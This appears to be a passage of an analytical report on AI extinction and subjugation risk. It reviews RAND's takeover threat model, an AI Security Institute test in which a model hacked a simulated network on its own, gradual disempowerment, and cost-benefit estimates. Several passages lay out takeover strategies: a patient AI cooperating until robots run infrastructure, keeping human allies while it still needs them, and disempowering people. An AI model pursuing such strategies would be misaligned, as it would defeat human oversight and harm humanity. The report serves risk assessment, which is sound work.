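This argument works well against a sudden attack by an AI that depends on people, but less well against a patient AI, which would have a reason to cooperate until robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate all three, so AI's dependence on people could shrink without any AI planning it. An AI that placed no value on its own survival might attack earlier, but it would then probably leave survivors it could no longer pursue.

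### Routes that human analysts miss

RAND's team examined known dangers. A much better planner might find one they had overlooked, just as a strong chess player finds moves a beginner doesn't consider.

A test of hacking ability offers some evidence for this. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's designers considered likely attacks, had the security design reviewed and deliberately left no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 of its attempts, without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

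The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company. But the model found a route that the designers had tried to exclude, and RAND's method cannot guard against that kind of surprise. The result is also relevant to the second of RAND's four abilities, because computers control many physical systems. It provides little evidence about the third, because nobody was there to detect the intrusion.

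Hacking is also easier for a machine than extermination is. A program can try thousands of approaches on a network and learn at once which ones work. A plan to kill people on remote islands depends on ships, weather and materials, and a failed attempt alerts the victims. Better planning can't make 12,000 warheads cover the planet, although a better planner might build something else. The possibility of an unknown method is a good reason to be less sure of RAND's conclusions, but nobody can say how likely such a method is.

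A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's answer to the study, argues that an AI that had already taken permanent control would not have to kill everyone quickly. It could make some people kill others, as human rulers have done in past genocides, and take as long as it liked to kill the rest. Dispersal and stored food would then protect people much less, because no free community would remain to organise a recovery. But this argument assumes that the AI has already completed the hardest step, which is defeating people who still have armies, governments and factories. RAND asked how an AI could do that.

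### Extinction as a side effect

RAND's team thought that none of the three scenarios they studied could happen by accident. The indifference argument suggests a fourth that might. Machines don't need food, breathable air or mild weather, so an economy they ran for their own purposes might make the Earth uninhabitable without any human or machine intending it.

Machines could overheat the Earth within decades. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a machine economy running on nuclear power started at humanity's current rate and doubled its energy use every three years, it would use about 82,000 terawatts after 36 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, so the planet would have to shed two-thirds more heat than it does now, and its average temperature would rise by tens of degrees. People could not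 wait this out in bunkers, because the machines would keep producing heat.

The doubling time is invented, and it is far shorter than any in economic history. Another sceptic in *Why They Disagree* objects that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway growth, and that a system that ruins its surroundings destroys itself. The first objection may well be right, and a shortage of fuel, metals or factories could stop the growth long before year 36. The second is less convincing, because machines could tolerate conditions that would kill people.

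This scenario requires only some of RAND's four abilities. The machines would have to keep running without human maintainers and control a lot of industry, but they would not need the goal of killing anyone. They might not need to hide if people had already lost the power to stop them. The scenario's likelihood therefore depends mostly on whether people lose control of an economy that machines can run alone.

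### AI as an amplifier of other hazards

AI can also make a disaster more likely while people remain in charge. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* gives the example of two nuclear powers whose race to develop AI turns into a military contest, which raises the chance that one strikes first. Here AI is a "risk factor", meaning something that increases another risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants about AI's effects on biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped to fund the work. The researchers use a formula common in national security:

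Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the resulting damage. AI could raise all three by giving attackers better tools, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. The formula multiplies the three factors, so if each rose by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73%. The researchers warn against taking the formula literally because the factors affect one another. For instance, attackers change their methods when defences improve.

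For now, they see AI mainly as a "capability multiplier" that strengthens existing means of coercion and has not created new kinds of violence. They also discuss AI systems as possible attackers in their own right, but describe the evidence from laboratory tests as early, limited and disputed.

The evidence that AI changes other hazards is strongest for hacking. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. But most cyberattacks fall far short of a global catastrophe, so even a large increase in hacking ability matters to a catalogue of such risks mainly because of the other hazards it could trigger.

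Researchers disagree more about biological weapons, largely over the importance of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people usually learn by doing. One view in *Why They Disagree* is that language models add little to ordinary sources of information, because real weapons work requires experience that no text can supply. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and may create a false sense of security. If this is right, compilers of risk catalogues should raise their estimates for engineered pandemics even if no AI ever escapes human control.

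### The same deaths under two entries

RAND's scenarios all use a weapon or process that a catalogue may already list under another name. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such case as a chain in which a superintelligent AI is the hazard, biological weapons are the event and human extinction is the consequence. Depending on how they sort risks, compilers could list this case under AI or pandemics, as with the earlier example of a virus that an AI system releases.

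The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 catalogue has five entries, including one for weapons of mass destruction and one for AI in military decision-making. The worst long-term danger in the AI entry involves nuclear command, so the weapons that killed people would fall under the weapons entry. Anyone who gave each entry a probability and added them up would count a nuclear war involving AI twice.

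The correct total for two overlapping entries, *A* and *B*, subtracts the shared cases:

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*)

Catalogues rarely report the last term, the overlap, but it can't be larger than the smaller entry. The table uses medians from the 2022 tournament to show how much the overlap could matter. It combines the figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens, first treating them as separate disasters and then assuming they overlap completely, so that the largest entry contains the other two.

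| Estimate for 2100 | No overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, specialists | 23% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 6.9% | 4% |
| Extinction, specialists | 4.6% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.46% | 0.38% |

The figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly. The true overlap is unknown but lies between these extremes. Simple addition could nearly double the specialists' total for catastrophes, but could raise the superforecasters' total for extinction by only about a fifth. If RAND is right that nuclear weapons can't kill everyone, the overlap for extinction comes mostly from disease.

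Cases where AI amplifies another risk need separate treatment. Suppose AI raises the chance of a nuclear war from 2% to 3% by speeding up decisions that people still make. The full 3% belongs in the nuclear entry. The compiler can note there that AI accounts for one percentage point, but adding that point to the AI entry as well would count it twice. A grid with rows for who is responsible and columns for what kills people avoids this double counting, because each disaster has only one box.

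Double counting could also affect AI's rank. Suppose the forecasters counted every shared disaster in both entries, and a compiler removes them all from AI's. In the most extreme case, this would lower the specialists' figure for extinction by AI from 3% to 1.45%, still above the 1% for engineered pathogens, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 0.3%, still four times their figure for nuclear war. AI would remain first in both lists. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the same correction could lower the specialists' figure for AI from 12% to 1% and the superforecasters' from 2.13% to zero, which would put AI last.

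## Would machines rule over people instead of killing them?

Subjugation, the other half of the machine entry, covers very different futures. Machines could force people to work for them. They could keep people as dependants, fed and sheltered but without a say, as in Posner's zoo. Or people could stay comfortable, and even keep their parliaments and bank accounts, while the important decisions pass permanently to machines.

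Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. All three futures can meet both conditions.

### What would a machine want with slaves?

Slaveholders forced people to work because human labour was the best they could get. A system able to overpower humanity could probably build something better, although perhaps not at once. Suppose an AI has taken control and needs to move loads around a building site. The daily costs below are invented, and each robot's price is spread over five years of use.

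| Cost per day | Captive | Early robot | Later robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | – | $33 | $5 |
| Food and shelter, or power and repairs | $8 | $7 | $1 |
| Guards | $4 | – | – |
| Total | $12 | $40 | $6 |
| Loads moved | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost per load | $12 | $40 | $2 |

While only the early robots exist, forced labour pays because a captive can move a load for less than a third of what it costs to use a robot. Once the later robots arrive, they can do a captive's daily work for $2, and the AI loses $10 a day on every captive it keeps. Dismissing the guards doesn't help much, because food and shelter alone cost four times what the work is worth.

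Forced labour therefore makes most sense during a transition, when an AI has power but too few robots. Even then, it might prefer to pay people. A willing worker who accepts $10 a day is cheaper than a captive, has less reason to sabotage the machinery and may never learn who the employer is. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the related point that an AI that kills fewer people may find it easier to keep human allies while it still needs them.

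Some economic writers think human labour would stay valuable for much longer. Noah Smith argues this from comparative advantage in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every job, because the better one's time is limited. Suppose the AI can't build any more of the later robots, and each could produce $90 a day by working on a chip factory instead. Moving three loads with a robot then costs the AI $90 in lost production, or $30 a load, so a human at $12 is cheaper again.

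This protection lasts only while machines are scarce. Econlib's *ai and comparative advantage* accepts the principle but notes that it doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. It cites a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to copy a worker's skills. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI that can replace people in every job, including jobs that don't exist yet. In the example, a free worker competing with the later robots would earn $2 a day and need $8 to live.

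The usual comparison is with horses. *on comparative advantage and agi* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than they used to. Human sport, performance and companionship might survive similarly because some human customers want a person to provide them, but a machine ruler need not share that preference.

Trade also requires two parties who can make agreements and keep them. A contributor to *comparative advantage and ai* argues that people fail to trade with mosquitoes because the two cannot coordinate, not because mosquitoes are weak, and that people might wipe out mosquitoes even if a deal were possible. A profitable bargain therefore does not guarantee safety, since the stronger side may find it simpler to take everything.

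An AI might keep slaves even if they used more resources than they produced, if its goal required human obedience. Greenblatt thinks training could leave a system with preferences about people, because so much of the training involves them, though he doubts that this is a large part of the danger. Without such an unusual goal, permanent slavery is the least plausible kind of subjugation, though films show it most often.

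### The price of a zoo

Keeping people as dependants needs a different explanation, because by then people would produce nothing useful to the machines. Greenblatt expects that an AI with full control and no reason to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But even a very weak reason to spare them might be enough, because he estimates that keeping people alive would delay the machines' expansion by less than a month, or at worst a year, and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space.

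He puts the chance that an AI would have some such weak motive at about 85%. It might care slightly about people, or expect a reward from other beings who do. He then allows a 20% chance that the motive fails to save people, for example because several AIs are racing and none can risk slowing down. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that an AI has such a motive and that it saves people.

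People could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI actively wanted them dead. Combining these dangers, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that if humanity survives, about 35% of people would die on average, or almost 3 billion. The expected share of deaths is then 25% + (75% × 35%), or about half of everyone alive. Extermination and subjugation can therefore overlap, because one takeover could kill billions of people and leave machines ruling the rest.

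Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter reasoned that getting a machine to care about people in the right way is most of the work of making it safe, so that work has probably failed if a machine has seized power. If the chance is 12.5%, Greenblatt's multiplication gives 10% instead of 70%. No experiment bears directly on either estimate of that chance.

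A human zoo could also be unpleasant. A machine with only a weak preference for human survival might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

### Losing control without a revolt

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose control without any machine seizing it. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need people who pay taxes and keep the country running. If AI does all of this better and more cheaply, these institutions no longer need people.

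In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes how the process would work across society. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and may learn to exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI no longer depends on democratic participation. Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. For instance, people who earn nothing have less political influence, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their incomes.

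*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset the goals that shape its future. No central authority exercises that ability, so people can lose it through many small decisions to hand work to machines, each sensible on its own. A hospital might let software assign its beds because the software does it better, and a bank might do the same with its loans. After enough such choices, no single institution can reverse course without falling behind its rivals.

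*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, connects this process to individual users. If teams of people and AI outcompete purely human teams by working faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, economically and culturally important work will drift away from what people value. The study treats this society-wide drift as more permanent than one person's reliance on a chatbot, so evidence of unhealthy reliance today is only a weak sign of the larger process.

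Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, raises the main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies, land and computers. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if AIs earn money, governments can tax it. Amadori and colleagues find that believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect the same, even those who foresee almost complete automation.

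But ownership depends on the state to enforce it, and an owner who can no longer work has nothing to fall back on if enforcement stops. Formal rights can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king neither sets the taxes nor decides how to spend them. The example also counts against the idea that power drifts away quietly, because English kings lost theirs through a civil war, an execution and a later revolution, all of which were obvious at the time.

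Davidson concludes that the more likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. This tyranny would fall outside the entry on machines, but it could be just as terrible for everyone else. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review of Posner's book, criticizes him for overlooking this danger and cites an estimate that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century.

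The outcome counts as subjugation by machines only if the few people at the top lose power too. Davidson doubts that they would. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and then make a deal with one another. A slow process would also give them time to respond. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

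In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit agrees that it would help if everyone had a loyal AI adviser, but argues that companies and governments would have them too, and could afford better ones. Someone suing a large company today has a chance of outwitting it because both sides think with human brains, whereas a cheap AI would probably lose to an expensive one. A company's AIs could also coordinate more easily than millions of personal AIs with different aims, so Kulveit thinks people would need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. This is a good answer to the hope that personal AI will protect ordinary people, but it does little to answer Davidson's point about presidents and chief executives, who would have the best AI available.

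Jedlička objects that the story leaves out resistance. Every reaction in it strengthens the trend, but in real societies people notice what is happening to them, organise and push back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Resistance might even start before the machines are ready, because people act on what they expect, as customers do when a rumour starts a run on a bank.

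History supports him on this, which makes a smooth loss of power unlikely. But resistance can fail, and some of its usual methods would become less effective. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people who wanted to resist would do better to act while their work still mattered. The argument explains fairly convincingly how most people could lose influence, but much less convincingly how everyone could.

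### How surveys miss it or merge it

Sandberg and Bostrom counted only deaths, as did the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, so permanent slavery for 8 billion people would not have counted in either case.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance of an AI takeover this century and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover ends in extinction. She would answer 2% if asked about extinction by AI and 8% if asked about takeover. A catalogue that printed only the 2% would leave out three-quarters of the cases she is worried about.

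The 2023 survey of AI researchers combined extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one figure, so an answer of 5% could mean 4.9% for extinction and 0.1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Kestin and Soares later did the same at Harvard.

The word "similarly" is also a problem, because respondents must decide how severe a loss of control must be to resemble extinction. Two researchers could both expect people to end up as comfortable dependants of machines, but one might consider that as bad as extinction and answer 30%, while the other might think it fairly pleasant and answer 1%. The survey would then record a disagreement about probability when the researchers disagree about ethics.

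Definitions of existential risk that include survival with ruined prospects, such as Bostrom's and Ord's, also contain a value judgement. Bostrom compares such survival to a life sentence in prison for a single person. One of his "crunches" is a stable world government like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. He admits that people must decide what is desirable before they can tell which futures are "shrieks".

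Authors also classify some cases differently. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without their consent so that they approve of it. Posner's mind-controlled slaves would therefore count as dead in Greenblatt's figures but as survivors in most others. Greenblatt also excludes power that AIs gain through payment or trade with humans, if the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. This leaves out much of what Kulveit describes.

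### Is it as bad as extinction?

Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future may see little difference between extermination and subjugation. If humanity could have filled thousands of centuries with worthwhile lives, a few billion people living in a reserve preserve only a small fraction of that value. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, warns in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that the future could be "sapped of most value". The profile also acknowledges uncertainty about the moral status of digital minds. If the machines had good lives, a world they ruled might contain a great deal of value, whether or not any humans survived.

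The answer changes for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Extinction would kill all of them, while comfortable dependence might leave many better fed and healthier than they are today. On this view a well-run zoo is a far smaller disaster than extinction, and possibly no disaster at all. A commenter on Kulveit's essay defends something close to this, comparing a good future to the life of a pet that depends on its owner and is well treated. (Owners also decide whether their pets breed and when to put them down.)

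If we judge outcomes by how life feels, survival can also be worse than extinction. Bostrom notes that listing extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive isn't worse. This is reasonable for ordinary human life, but it might not hold for people whom machines kept in lasting misery. "Subjugation" therefore covers some futures much better than extinction and others worse than it, which makes it hard to assign the word a single level of harm.

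Others object to domination itself. A long tradition in political philosophy holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can stop being kind at any time. By that standard, machine rule is a grave wrong even if nobody suffers. Davidson has some sympathy for handing over power, since people are selfish and often incompetent. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The two positions are compatible if people can take the power back. Once they can't, they depend on the machines staying as wise and well-meaning as they were at the start.

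On almost any of these views, survival has the advantage that humanity might recover, except where the survivors' lives are worse than death. Nobody could be certain that a loss of control was permanent. Machines might break down or change their aims, and people might find an unforeseen way to resist. Extinction leaves nobody to recover, so a 5% chance of recovery over the following thousand years would give someone who cared about the long-run future a strong reason to prefer subjugation.

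## How much does the risk weigh when its probability is low?

An unlikely disaster can still deserve money and attention if it would do enough harm. Its expected loss is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Posner used this measure in 2004 to judge whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, was worth the tiny chance that it would destroy the Earth. The same method works for AI, although the answer depends heavily on a few assumptions.

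### Posner's $60 million a year

Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and put the chance that the collider would cause it at 1 in 10 million a year. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $60 million a year.

*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) explains how Posner arrived at the $600 trillion. He doubled the world's population, then about 6 billion, to 12 billion as a rough allowance for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000.

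That is very low by the usual standards. Economists infer the value of a life from the money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, a thousand of them receive $7 million in total for one expected death, so one "statistical life" is worth $7 million. Posner thought this figure too high for a global catastrophe because it came from rich countries and from risks much larger than one in a million, and people seem to ignore very small risks. Parson finds the argument about small risks unconvincing. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but someone who pays $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death still values their life at $7 million.

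Posner called his figures "arbitrary", according to Rosen, because nobody can calculate the real chance of such an accident. He chose 1 in 10 million, a point between two scientific estimates that were then a hundredfold apart. At that probability, the risk cost about $500 million over ten years, more than the net benefit of about $400 million he expected from the collider, so it should not run. Parson shows that with the lower of the two estimates, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider should run.

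More broadly, Parson complains that Posner applies his method unevenly. Posner values a life at $50,000 only for risks below one in a million a year. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000, he switches to $2 million. With 12 billion lives at stake, a risk just below the threshold would cost $600 million a year and one just above it $24 billion. For bioterrorism, where the remedies restrict civil liberties, he argues from intuition instead of relying on the calculation. He never did the calculation for superintelligent machines, although the same odds of extinction would have produced the same $60 million.

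### Expected deaths from machines and asteroids

Counting deaths avoids the argument about what a life is worth. Parson reports an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year from asteroid impacts, almost all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. This is an average over a very long time, and in nearly every year asteroids kill nobody.

To get a comparable figure for AI, one can multiply the 8.2 billion people now alive by the chance of extinction, then divide by the number of years the forecast covers. The table does this for several estimates, including those from the 2022 forecasting tournament:

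| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, all sizes | – | 1,000–10,000 |
| AI, college graduates answering in odds | 1 in 30 million by 2100 | 3 or 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | about 400,000 |
| AI, specialists | 3% by 2100 | about 3.2 million |

The superforecasters' estimate is well under 1%, but it still implies at least 40 times as many expected deaths as the risk from asteroids. The true gap is probably wider, because astronomers have found many more of the large asteroids since Parson wrote in 2007. At Posner's lower dollar value for a life, the same estimate comes to about $29 billion a year, nearly 500 times the figure for the collider. His own rule would give a larger amount, because he uses the lower value only for risks below a certain probability, and a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000 is far above that threshold.

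AI outranks asteroids here only if the forecasters' probability is roughly right. Expected deaths from AI would fall below 10,000 a year if the chance of extinction by 2100 were less than about 1 in 10,000, and below 1,000 if it were less than about 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' estimate would have to be 40 times too high for asteroids to outrank AI, even using the upper figure for asteroid deaths. The tournament's groups disagreed by much less than that. But the graduates' answers fell 600,000-fold when the survey switched from percentages to odds, so a 40-fold error is possible if people cannot judge very small probabilities at all.

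The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this problem in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his review of Posner's book for Issues in Science and Technology. If nobody knows how large the risks are, he asked, how can anyone know that society does too little about some and too much about others? He still thought economics could help people frame their choices. The threshold of 1 in 10,000 helps in that way. A planner only has to decide whether the chance is above or below it, which is easier than choosing between 0.38% and 3%, though it can still be too hard.

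Someone who considers permanent rule by machines nearly as bad as extinction would need to add to these figures, since they count only deaths.

### How much does a death in 2100 count?

Governments usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a yearly discount rate *d*, a benefit *n* years away counts for 1/(1 + *d*)ⁿ of its full value. The usual reasons are that people prefer to have things sooner and that money spent today could earn a return elsewhere.

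Seen from the end of 2026, a life saved in 2050 counts for about half at a discount rate of 3% and a fifth at 7%. A life saved in 2100 counts for about a ninth at 3% and 1/150 at 7%. The rate therefore matters much more if superintelligence is 70 years away than if it is 20 years away. The AI risk weighs least against asteroids if all of the superforecasters' 0.38% falls in 2100, while asteroids cause 10,000 expected deaths every year until then. Even then, the discounted expected deaths from AI are 12 times those from asteroids at 3%, but only about 1.5 times at 7%.

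Over longer periods, discounting gives future people almost no weight. Stone repeats Posner's example that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Many philosophers think that when a person is born should not affect the value of their life, but giving every future person full weight also has drastic results.

In his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom showed how much a tiny reduction in extinction risk could be worth. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. On this view, even a very small chance of preventing extinction can matter more than most other good things a government could do.

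Counting future people has little effect on AI's lead over asteroids, but it greatly changes the comparison with nuclear war. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, but only a 0.074% chance of one that kills everyone. If every disaster short of extinction kills exactly a tenth, their estimates imply about 38 million expected deaths from nuclear war by 2100 and 45 million from AI. If such disasters kill 30% on average, the expected deaths are 103 million from nuclear war and 74 million from AI. A government that considers only people alive today could therefore accept all the superforecasters' figures and still put nuclear war first. Someone who cares mainly about the long future will instead compare the chances of extinction, which are higher for AI.

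### Does a dangerous future lower the stakes?

Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity could last a billion years once it survives the present dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*, which he published in 2023. Suppose each century of human life has the value *v*, and each century brings the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

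*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%. A high background risk makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, because the people saved can still die in the next.

Reducing this century's risk by Δ is worth Δ × *v*/*r*. Eliminating the superforecasters' entire 0.38% would add about two years of human life at the present scale if the background risk were 20% per century, and 38 years if it were 1%. Both are large benefits, but neither is close to Bostrom's billion years. Humanity could expect that much time only if the risk were as low as about 1 in 10 million per century.

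Permanently removing one danger does more, but the other dangers still limit the gain. Suppose Ord's estimates applied to every century, with a total risk of 17%, of which AI contributed 10 percentage points. Eliminating AI's share for good would leave a risk of 7% per century and raise the expected length of the future from about five centuries to 13, more than doubling its value.

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion often reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will become very low if people learn to manage new technologies. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. But even a modest chance that it is true can make the average value of 1/*r* very large. If there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it soon falls to 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1,000, almost all of it from the case where risk falls. If risk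 were certain to stay at 20%, the value would be 5.

Thorstad's argument applies only to the value of future centuries. It doesn't reduce the harm of killing people alive today, so the estimate of 400,000 expected deaths a year doesn't depend on what happens after 2100.

### How much should governments pay?

Expected loss measures how serious a risk is, but how much to spend on it also depends on whether spending helps. Posner tried to avoid this difficulty by working backwards from actual spending to the probability that would justify it. The 2-kilometre asteroid would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion, and the United States spent about $4 million a year on the danger. He reasoned that this would be the right amount only if the yearly chance of impact were about 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was thousands of times higher, so he concluded that the country should spend more.

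Parson objects that this compares the total loss with the total spending, when it should compare an extra dollar with the loss it prevents. If nothing can reduce a risk, the best amount to spend is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a 1% increase in spending always lowers the probability by 0.1%, the best budget is a tenth of the remaining expected loss. Posner's result also depends on what counts as protection. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* points out that Posner's figure of $2 billion a year for bioterrorism left out intelligence work, military action and medical research that would help in an attack. Spending on protection against AI is similarly hard to count, because companies already pay to make their systems reliable and it is hard to say how much of that work would help prevent a takeover.

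Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate what an extra programme would achieve. They propose that the United States spend less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as the death of at least 5 billion people, and think the programme would lower its probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

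1. With a world population of about 9 billion, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. A reduction of 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US transport department's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

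The programme passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to foreigners are excluded, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, the benefits are over 20 times the cost, assuming a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%.

This argument is much less demanding than Bostrom's. Shulman and Thornley think a government that gave full weight to all possible future people would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens, such as cuts to medical care and pensions, for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept that. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about as much as their own safety is worth to them, which still supports spending far more than governments have so far.

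The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 possible versions of the coming decade and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Nobody has measured this. Most of the money would also go on pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the case for the whole programme does not necessarily justify the part about AI.

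Under the same strict assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI risk alone would have to save about 2,800 American lives in expectation to pay for itself. If the superforecasters' risk is spread evenly until 2100, about 160,000 Americans die in expectation each decade, so removing less than 2% of the risk would be enough. At the graduates' odds of 1 in 30 million, only one or two Americans die in expectation each decade, so no programme of that size could be worthwhile. A probability below 1% can therefore justify billions of dollars, but only if the spending noticeably reduces the risk.

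### Jones's calculation for AI

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000.

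In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk that arrives after *T* years. The best share of income to spend each year is roughly

*s* ≈ *φδV* − 1/(*ξT*)

Here *δ* is the risk if people spend nothing, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's national output would eliminate. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of income. If the formula gives a negative number, people should spend nothing.

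Jones's main case has a 1% risk after ten years, with *φ* and *ξ* both at a half and *V* at about 120. The approximation is poor for values this large, but the exact equation gives 15.8% of output every year. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%, and it falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Adding one future generation the size of the present one to the main case raises the figure to 29.5%.

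Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a whole year's output, or $85,000 per person, removes half of that. This reduction of a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life, so the spending fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The percentages seem to be too high because the model sets ten years of spending against a life valued in single years of income, and so counts the cost only once.

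The basic idea still holds despite this problem, because avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If spending 1% of output for ten years removed half of such a risk, each person would pay about $8,500 for a benefit of $50,000. The case for large budgets therefore depends on finding safety work far more effective than Jones assumes. His calculation also includes misuse of AI, so only part of the benefit counts toward the entry on extermination or subjugation by AI.

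### What would slowing AI cost?

Governments could also reduce the risk by delaying AI or refusing to build its most powerful forms, but they would lose whatever benefits it would have brought. Parson thought the collider posed a similar choice, because the only obvious protection was to restrict the research. He doubted that a calculation would settle such a decision, since people disagree about how much danger a society should accept to gain knowledge.

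Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how large a risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In one comparison, an economy run by AI grows by 30% a year, while an economy that people still control grows by 1.75%. The AI economy comes with a chance that everyone dies at once. The acceptable chance depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who already have a lot, which economists measure with a number *θ*. At a 3% discount rate, the results are:

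| *θ* | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any chance short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
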